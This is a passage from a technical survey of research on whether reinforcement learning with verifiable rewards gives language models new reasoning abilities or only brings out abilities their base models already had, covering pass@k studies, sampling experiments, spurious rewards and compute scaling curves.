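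Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect from RLVR. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into a Qwen2.5 maths model with 7 billion weights, and the distilled model clearly beat its base model at every k. So a network of that size was capable of more than RLVR had achieved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of current RLVR models is bounded by that of their base models, though they left open whether more training, better exploration or multi-step environments would change this.

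They also ran their own training, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, similar new problems | Pass@256, similar new problems | Pass@1, MATH500 | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These numbers are less one-sided than the conclusion. After 150 steps, the trained model was 0.8 points behind the base model on one set and one point ahead on the other. A model trained with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, finished slightly ahead of the base model on every set. The first model's steady decline after step 150 is more worrying. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps means about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, so training too long on too few problems may explain part of the decline.

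### How the curves cross

The pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross even on a test with only two problems. Suppose the base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The base model's average pass@k is 1 − 0.95^k, and the trained model's is (1 − 0.1^k) / 2, because it always scores zero on the second problem.

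| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate as the base model but covers half as many problems. It is the better choice for someone who needs an answer on the first try, but the base model is better for someone who has a reliable checker and can make 14 attempts.

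Training on one problem can make a model less likely to solve a second because the network uses the same weights for both. Making one method more likely on the first problem can make the method needed for the second less likely. To check whether the trained models did worse only because their answers were less varied, Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of those models' sampling until it matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems at large k.

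### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the right answers base models reach only after many attempts don't come from correct reasoning. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. The paper therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct.

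They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Ordinary pass@k showed the same crossing that Yue and colleagues found. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The training made little difference on two easier sets and none on Minerva, perhaps because the model had practised only on maths problems with whole-number answers.

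There were too many chains of thought to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used another language model, with 8 billion weights, as the judge. They ran it several times on each attempt, tried stricter and looser rules for combining the results, and read some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge might still grade a base model's patchy working lower than a trained model's fuller explanations, even when both are equally sound.

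Wen and colleagues also explain why RLVR can improve reasoning when the checker looks only at answers. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups of attempts, GRPO's average advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β) / σ for flawed reasoning.

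With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. But this result covers only the question in training, so the model could still get worse at other questions. A flawed attempt that reaches the right answer by luck also still earns the full reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B, the model was soon answering most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

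Lucky guesses probably account for much of the crossing on AIME, but they can't account for all of it. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On AIME, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge. They also saw the curves cross in programming, where guessing rarely works because a program has to pass every test.

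### Longer training and better-chosen problems

Earlier RLVR runs may have been too short or used the wrong problems. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues, tested much longer training. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored much. The team reported new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but acknowledged that pass@k had fallen in some cases. Yue and colleagues found in their own run that more steps on a narrow set of problems can reduce coverage, so if ProRL's explanation is right, the variety of problems matters as well as the length of training.

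The difficulty of the problems matters too. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled what the base model had already seen, the largest unknown in these experiments. They pretrained models with 100 million weights entirely on artificial word problems, such as working out how many animals a zoo has from a chain of clues. Each pretraining problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems of a chosen length and measured pass@128, counting a solution only if every step was correct.

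| Length of test problems | Base model | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | solved nearly all | none, whatever the model practised on |
| 11–14 operations | solved some | rose after practice on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | solved almost none | rose after practice on 11–14 operations |

The largest gain, 42 points, came from training at what Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence, on problems the model fails at first but solves within many attempts. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which were far too hard for the base model, didn't work.

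This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on familiar kinds of mathematics that the base models had largely covered, where pass@k at large k has little room to rise and some room to fall. Zhang's strict marking also answers the objection about guesses. But Zhang's experiment used a very small network, and the new problems were longer chains of operations the model could already perform. It therefore shows that RLVR can extend a skill much further than pretraining did, but not that RLVR can create a new one.

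A second experiment suggests that reinforcement learning needs at least a little relevant pretraining to build on. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on long problems in one setting and only two-step problems in another, then gave them reinforcement learning on both. If the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model never learned to handle it. With 1%, it learned to solve even 20-step problems there. At equal compute, adding a stage of ordinary next-token training on harder problems before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems.

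A developer can also help a model learn to solve problems that are out of reach by giving it a few worked solutions. In their June 2026 experiments with a stronger teacher, Cai and colleagues added only 20 to 43 of these per round. Averaged over five models and three maths tests, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models' score, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. The models learned to solve 226 of the 538 problems that had been out of reach, but the number unsolved fell only to 350, so they must have lost the ability to solve 38 others.

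The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely around its average. It cut the Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the method with a teacher produced. Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low, though. A distilled DeepSeek reasoning model got 0% on the 2024 AIME at the first attempt, so the test conditions may have lowered the models' scores, and part of the gain may come from learning to cope with those conditions.

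### Building skills out of other skills

Zhang's models learned to carry out longer chains. Other experiments test whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two of them in a row. For example, if f reverses a word and g doubles its first letter, then g(f("cat")) is "ttac".

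After this training, the model could combine functions in pairs it had not been trained on. It also solved about 30% of problems with three functions and 15% of problems with four, up from almost none. Training it to imitate its own correct answers on the same two-function problems (rejection fine-tuning) had no such effect. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model very good at those but no better at combining them. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well when given many attempts.

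Other experiments also suggest that models need to practice problems that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that practice on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. To build an agent that can plan a trip, a developer would therefore do better to train it on planning whole trips than on thousands of single calls to a booking system.

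It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if the models' earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it achieved nothing, even though the models could do each part. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan's result. One possible reason is that Llama had already seen many nested functions in the code it was pretrained on, so it may have started with some ability to combine steps that these models lacked.

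The gap between what a model can already do and the first problems it trains on also matters. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a harder version of the string task, with four functions per problem. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Models that first trained on worked examples of compositions started at 40 to 48%, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 50 to 61%.

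Reinforcement learning does better than imitating the same correct answers because it is more selective, according to *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, an ICML workshop paper. In that comparison, rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, a lot of them invalid, whereas reinforcement learning concentrated on valid procedures that the model could reuse. The difference did not come from how much the model explored.

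*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of models' solutions, which pass@k alone does not reveal. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than any they had trained on, and they wrote expressions with shapes they had not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions, which split into parts of similar size, before deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable on some nested forms.

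Results on harder mathematics are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on individual skills but usually failed problems that required combining two of them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different kind of strategy. RLVR can build new procedures from familiar parts, but the evidence that it finds new kinds of methods is much weaker.

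### Gains and losses in the same model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes with one training recipe. They gave two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 maths problems. (The Gemma model had already had some post-training.) They then drew 1,024 answers to every test problem:

| Test | Model | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
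|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests | Qwen | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| MATH500 | Gemma | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
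| CodeContests | Gemma | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In mathematics, pass@1 rose in all six cases, but pass@1024 fell in five of them. On BoxNet, a planning task in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets, coverage rose substantially for both models, even though neither had trained on it. The base models rarely solved BoxNet tasks, so they had more room to improve.

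The AIME changes are too small to support either side. Each exam has only 30 questions. On the 2024 exam, the trained Qwen model failed to solve two questions that the base model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On the 2025 exam, the trained model solved two questions that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that, on each exam, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance half the time (p = 0.5).

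On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen base model reached 100% within 1,024 attempts and the trained model reached 97.5%. These scores are almost no evidence of ability in science, because blind guessing among four options gets 99% within 16 attempts. The trained model scored lower because it consistently gave the same wrong answers.

Some changes on individual problems are far too large to be noise. In one BoxNet task, the model has to deliver three boxes and first move one of them to a neighbouring square. Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before training, which puts its original success rate below about 0.29% with 95% confidence. After training, it succeeded in 749 attempts, or 73%. In the pair of attempts that Cheng and colleagues describe, the original model delivered only one box, while the trained model delivered all three. Training therefore led Gemma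 to usually complete a task that it had almost never completed before, although a sceptic could say that it already knew how to move a box and learned only to keep going until it had met every goal.

Losses can be as large as gains. Qwen's first-try accuracy on CodeContests rose to 31.6% when Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to its training. The trained model solved 12 problems that the base model never solved, but it failed every attempt at 22 that the base model had solved at least once. One of those 22 asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, but every program the trained model wrote was too slow.

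### Which methods survive training

Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions, drawn from six tests, from Qwen before the maths training and another 16 after it. Another language model grouped the answers by route, meaning the main idea behind the solution. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a route that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

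That second figure is weaker evidence of novelty than it looks, because a route that the base model takes 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. A better comparison would be a second batch of 16 base answers, which would also contain some routes missing from the first. In the paper's clearest example, 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search and none of the base answers did. The base model might still have used it up to 17% of the time, so training could have only made an existing method much more common.

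Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model in which exactly this happens. It has a fixed library of strategies. Faced with a question, the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that worked on similar training questions, and in the limit only the most favoured set survives on a new question. The strategies in that set keep their original proportions. The chance of picking one that works becomes

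(base model's probability of strategies that survive and work) / (base model's probability of all strategies that survive)

Suppose the base model compares every pair 90% of the time, sorts 9% of the time and uses binary search 1% of the time. If training eliminates pairwise comparison and keeps the ratio between the other two, the model will sort 90% of the time and use binary search 10% of the time. Its success rate then rises from 1% to 10% on a question that needs binary search, but falls from 90% to zero on one that needs pairwise comparison.

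From this they derive conditions under which coverage must fall or rise. With N attempts, what matters is how many questions have a success rate near 1/N. Taking N = 1,024 and setting the affected share of questions at 20%, the conditions are:

- **Loss.** On at least 20% of the questions, no working strategy survives training. On all but 5% at most, the base model had a better than 0.29% chance. The base model's pass@1024 is then more than 10 points higher.
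- **Gain.** On at least 20% of the questions, the base model had a chance of at most 0.024%. On all but 5% at most, the trained model has a better than 0.29% chance. The trained model's pass@1024 is then more than 5 points higher.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the trained Qwen model's BoxNet result doesn't meet the condition for a gain, because the model still failed about half the tasks. The derivation also assumes that the model carries out every working strategy perfectly. But it does show that pass@k can rise without any new strategy. A rise in coverage therefore can't prove that RLVR invented a strategy, nor can a fall prove that it is unable to.

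### Whether one success in 1,024 is an ability

These experiments are also small by the standards of commercial training. The open models in them have at most 32 billion weights. Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run used about 460,000 attempts and Cheng's main runs used about 1.6 million, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero in early 2025. Nearly all the experiments used problems with a single answer checked at the end, so they can't show what happens to coverage when a model is trained for months in environments with many steps.

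A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as being able to solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts can solve the problem in one sense, and that sense is useful for a formal proof or a program with good tests, because a checker will find the one success. OpenAI ran o1 a thousand times on each AIME problem, so making that many attempts isn't unreasonable. The narrowing of coverage therefore matters to people who search for proofs this way, and they might benefit from keeping an earlier version of the model for problems the trained one fails to solve.

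Most work has no such checker, which makes the one good answer hard to find among 1,023 bad ones. Success rates also multiply over the steps of a long job. If training raises a model's success rate at each step from 5% to 90%, a test of the separate steps may show only sharpening, but the chance of finishing ten steps in a row rises from about one in ten trillion to 35%. But if training has eliminated the only method that works for one of the steps, the model will never finish.

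## What reinforcement learning changes in a model's answers

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, but it doesn't measure which part of an answer training improved. To find out, researchers keep the base model's weights fixed, change how it writes in one specific way, and measure how much of the trained model's advantage it gains. If a simple change recovers the whole advantage, RLVR probably taught the model little else.

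### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RLVR only sharpens a model, the same sharpening should be possible without RLVR. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which gives each complete answer a probability proportional to p^α, where p is its probability under the base model. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

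Developers already use a cruder kind of sharpening called low-temperature sampling, which applies the power to each next token separately and so ignores where that token leads. Suppose a base model can open its answer in two ways. Opening A always leads to the same answer, which has a probability of 40%. Opening B leads to three different answers with probabilities of 20% each. With α = 4, the two methods choose differently:

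| | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| Opening B | 60% | 84% | 16% |

Low temperature favours B because B is the more likely first step, while the power distribution favours A because A leads to the most likely complete answer. Using the power distribution helps if a model's most likely answers also tend to be right.

Computing the power distribution exactly would require adding up every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a stretch of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The procedure then keeps the old or new version by a rule that favours the one the base model rates as likelier. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, but no training and no checker. They compared it with GRPO on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

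| Model | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain. But low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, so more than half of GRPO's apparent gain came from comparing it with a base model sampled at full randomness. The Phi result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that GRPO run hardly worked. Power sampling also beat GRPO on a programming test, though the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics.

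### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling, with the same limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, did not consistently improve accuracy. It scored 13.8% on the 2025 exam, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely next token scored 13.3% with a fraction of the computation. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of answers that never reached a final result, from 12% to 22%.

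Even on MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three pairs of models. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's result is probably due to the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues already sampled from the base model at a fairly low temperature.

They then used the trained model to replace some of the base model's tokens. At each step, the program gave both models the text so far and compared the token each rated most likely. If the tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual; otherwise, the program inserted the trained model's token. It did this at about 4% of positions, and the base model generated the rest.

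| How the answer is written | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, plus the base model's own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

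The 90.5% has a wide margin of error (77% to 109%), but the same method also recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain on MATH500 for two Qwen models and a Llama model.

All 1,920 mixed answers began with "Alright", because the trained model nearly always starts that way. Forcing only that first word on the base model recovered about a third of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points of accuracy, and most of that depended on using the trained model's choice. Stopping the base model from sampling randomly at the same positions gave a much smaller improvement.

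Few of these later choices look like reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct mixed answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes. Opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait", and the prefix "Re", made up only 2.6%, though some of them clearly mattered. In one answer, after the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809, the trained model supplied "Wait", and the answer went on to check for double counting.

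Inserting words like "Wait" by a fixed rule did not work. One rule inserted "Wait" at points where the trained model often used it, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer, so the benefit must depend on where the word appears and what follows it. A more selective rule might do better. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where the two models' predictions differ most, but it doesn't identify which token to write there.

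The mixed answers also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole answer, in proportions that matched the mixed method's ordinary accuracy, solved only 61.45%. So the trained models' better choices don't have to come with the narrowing that often makes these models fall behind at large *k*. However, the mixed method runs both models at every step, so the same number of attempts takes more computation.

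### How a few tokens can change a whole answer

The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% that came from the trained model amounted to about 250 tokens per answer. Each of these became part of the text that the base model had to continue. With them, the base model's answers grew from an average of 3,248 tokens to almost the length of the trained model's.

Small improvements at each step also compound, as they did in Huang's multiplication experiments. If an AIME solution required ten correct choices, raising the success rate on each from 80% to 85% would raise accuracy from 10.7% to 19.7%. This increase is roughly the gap between these two models, although nobody knows how many choices a real solution contains.

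The 4% measures how often the two models disagree, not how much the trained model learned. To produce the right token where they disagree, the trained model has to process the whole solution so far, as it does at every step. A good mathematician might rescue a student's proof by changing three lines, and the number of words changed wouldn't show how much the mathematician knows. The experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability to choose these tokens or strengthened an existing preference for them. It does show that the base model can write the long stretches in between, including the algebra, once something else has made those choices.

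### Where the opening words get their effect

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger effects from an opening. Making the base model Olmo-3-7B start its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%. In the paper's own training runs, GRPO made these openings far more common, raising the probability of the Olmo opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Most of the change in the model's predictions was in the first two tokens.

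The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo's training data, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. In the intermediate stage of training, after most of pretraining, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and trained the model again. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay" in the same model. The opening word raises accuracy because the model has learned what kind of text usually follows it.

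This fits Millidge's estimate that most of the improvement comes from training on synthetic reasoning text before reinforcement learning starts. If so, reinforcement learning may partly teach the model to retrieve what it learned from that text.

It isn't clear why an opening recovered nearly everything in Wang's tests and only 35% in Zhang's. Zhang's team used different models, trained them on harder competition problems for longer than Wang's 300 steps, and allowed much shorter answers in testing. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they warn that training in several stages may add abilities that no opening could bring out.

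### Rewards that carry no information

The strangest evidence for the elicitation view comes from training with bad rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems but with different rules for handing out the reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
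| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Random or wrong rewards mostly didn't help other models, and Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse. Such rewards also did little for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model's training data ended, and correct rewards did clearly better on that test.

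Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 61% of the time when they contained code and 35% when they didn't. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with random rewards. Telling the model to start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 22 points.

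It is harder to explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit, since their effects should cancel out. Shao's team attributes this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates would then favour whatever the model already does often. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by switching clipping off, and accuracy often improved anyway. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, which seems too few to matter. They think random rewards do less damage to strong models because most of those models' answers are right, leaving fewer wrong ones to reinforce.

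In their set-up, the same Qwen model started at about 64%, and random rewards added only 6 points. Much of the original 21-point gain may therefore have come from making up for an unsuitable prompt. Shao's team had also noticed that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise the model's score.

Contamination is another possible cause. If the test problems were in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning might only make the model better at recalling the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH500 problems word for word after seeing the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination also weakens Karan and Du's best result, which used the same model and test, because power sampling favours high-probability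 text, including memorised solutions.

But contamination can't explain everything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic word problems and trained saved copies of OLMo-2 on them:

| Copy of OLMo-2 | Accuracy before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | close to 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
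| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly into the intermediate stage | 13.5% | large | 26.8 |

The model couldn't have memorised these problems, yet random rewards sometimes helped once the intermediate stage had begun. Across twelve copies of the model from that stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies had an average gain of more than 10 points. The 26.8-point gain was averaged over eight runs, and most of it came from the four that reached 59% or more.

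In the middle row, which starts from the end of pretraining, correct rewards took the model from 2.5% to an average of 82%, while random ones took it to about 7%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the information in the reward. The experiments with bad rewards show that a gain by Qwen2.5 on an old maths test is poor evidence that the model learned anything from its reward, not that the reward is irrelevant in general. Shao and colleagues say in the 2026 revision of their paper that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

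### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

The experiments described so far were based on the assumption that the chain of thought produces the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a model's chain of thought short at successive points, made it answer immediately, and measured how likely it was to give the same answer as after the full text. If the cuts make no difference, the written reasoning has no effect on the answer.

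One study trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had already learned to follow instructions, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy generally rose, but on 19 of the 40 the model's reasoning came to matter less for its answer. On 18, the reasoning had almost no influence after training. A separate test measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and this became harder on 17 kinds of puzzle. The reasoning reliably became more important only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

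This probably happens because the checker scores only the final answer. If the network can learn to produce that answer directly, the reward does nothing to keep its written reasoning relevant. When the team trained the model to answer without reasoning, it did about as well or better on the puzzles where the reasoning had become irrelevant.

This complicates both sides of the argument. Accuracy can rise after RLVR without an improvement in reasoning ability, even when the model writes out plausible steps. But on those puzzles, reinforcement learning did improve the answers the network can give without writing out any steps, and a better choice of opening words can't easily explain that.

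The problem also looks fixable. A small number of good worked examples before RLVR made the reasoning matter much more, and so did adding the two measurements to the reward, which left accuracy unchanged. The result may not apply to hard problems, because a model that needs thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve an AIME problem probably can't produce the answer without them.

### Does reinforcement learning teach reasoning?

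These experiments make it unlikely that RLVR builds mathematical reasoning from nothing. The base models could already do the algebra, check their work and write long solutions, at least when given the right opening or a few hundred well-placed tokens. Reinforcement learning probably didn't create R1-Zero's self-checking, even though the model started to write "wait" during training.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that RLVR teaches a model what to do next when it is unsure. On AIME, sharper sampling, a fixed opening and fixed rules for pausing all fell well short of the trained model, so its choices depend on the problem in a way that nobody has yet reduced to simple rules. Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of what people mean by reasoning well, and it matters more as tasks get longer. If this is what reinforcement learning improves, scaling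 it could keep producing gains as long as the base model can carry out the steps between choices.

The leading developers' models may not work the same way, because these experiments, like the pass@k ones, were small by commercial standards. Zhang's main training run used about 470,000 attempts at maths problems, and the tests of openings and pause words used a single model with 4 billion weights. Longer training on longer tasks might teach frontier models procedures that their base models couldn't continue even when given the right tokens. It might equally keep adjusting only a small share of choices, with the remaining improvement coming from better base models.

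Outsiders could start to test this by repeating the token replacement on DeepSeek-V3 Base and R1-Zero, both of which DeepSeek has released. A developer could repeat it at intervals during a much longer training run. If a few borrowed tokens still recover about 90% of the gain, the elicitation view becomes much more convincing. If that share falls steadily as training goes on, reinforcement learning is adding abilities that the base model doesn't have.

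## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

Pass rates in a long reinforcement learning run usually climb quickly, then level off. The experiments described so far mostly compared a model before and after training. Judging whether scaling leads to AGI also requires knowing how the gains change with more compute and what determines where they stop.

### Fitting a curve to a training run

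Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the relationship with a log-sigmoid law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, and R(C) is the average pass rate at that point on problems held back from training.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
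- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

If R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the pass rate at C_mid is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40. At ten times C_mid it is 0.2 + 0.4/1.1, or about 0.56, and at a hundred times it is about 0.60. The first tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 16 percentage points and the second about 3. With B = 2, the pass rate would reach about 0.60 after the first tenfold increase, but no value of B can raise it above 0.6.

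The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics. Every 100 steps, the team measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. The longest run lasted 7,400 steps and took 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many hours for R1-Zero, though on slower chips and with a far larger model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it predicted the second half closely. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its weights for each token, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checking it up to 45,000.

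The sigmoid fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645 for the small model, and the run leveled off near 0.65. The accuracy of the prediction depended on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, and 0.74 when the team excluded more of the early data. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. These checks cover only a doubling or tripling of compute, while arguments about AGI often involve factors of a thousand or more.

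### What raises the ceiling

The team named its final recipe ScaleRL. It consists of existing techniques that did well in their tests, most of which changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | higher ceiling; Scout overtook the small model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute |
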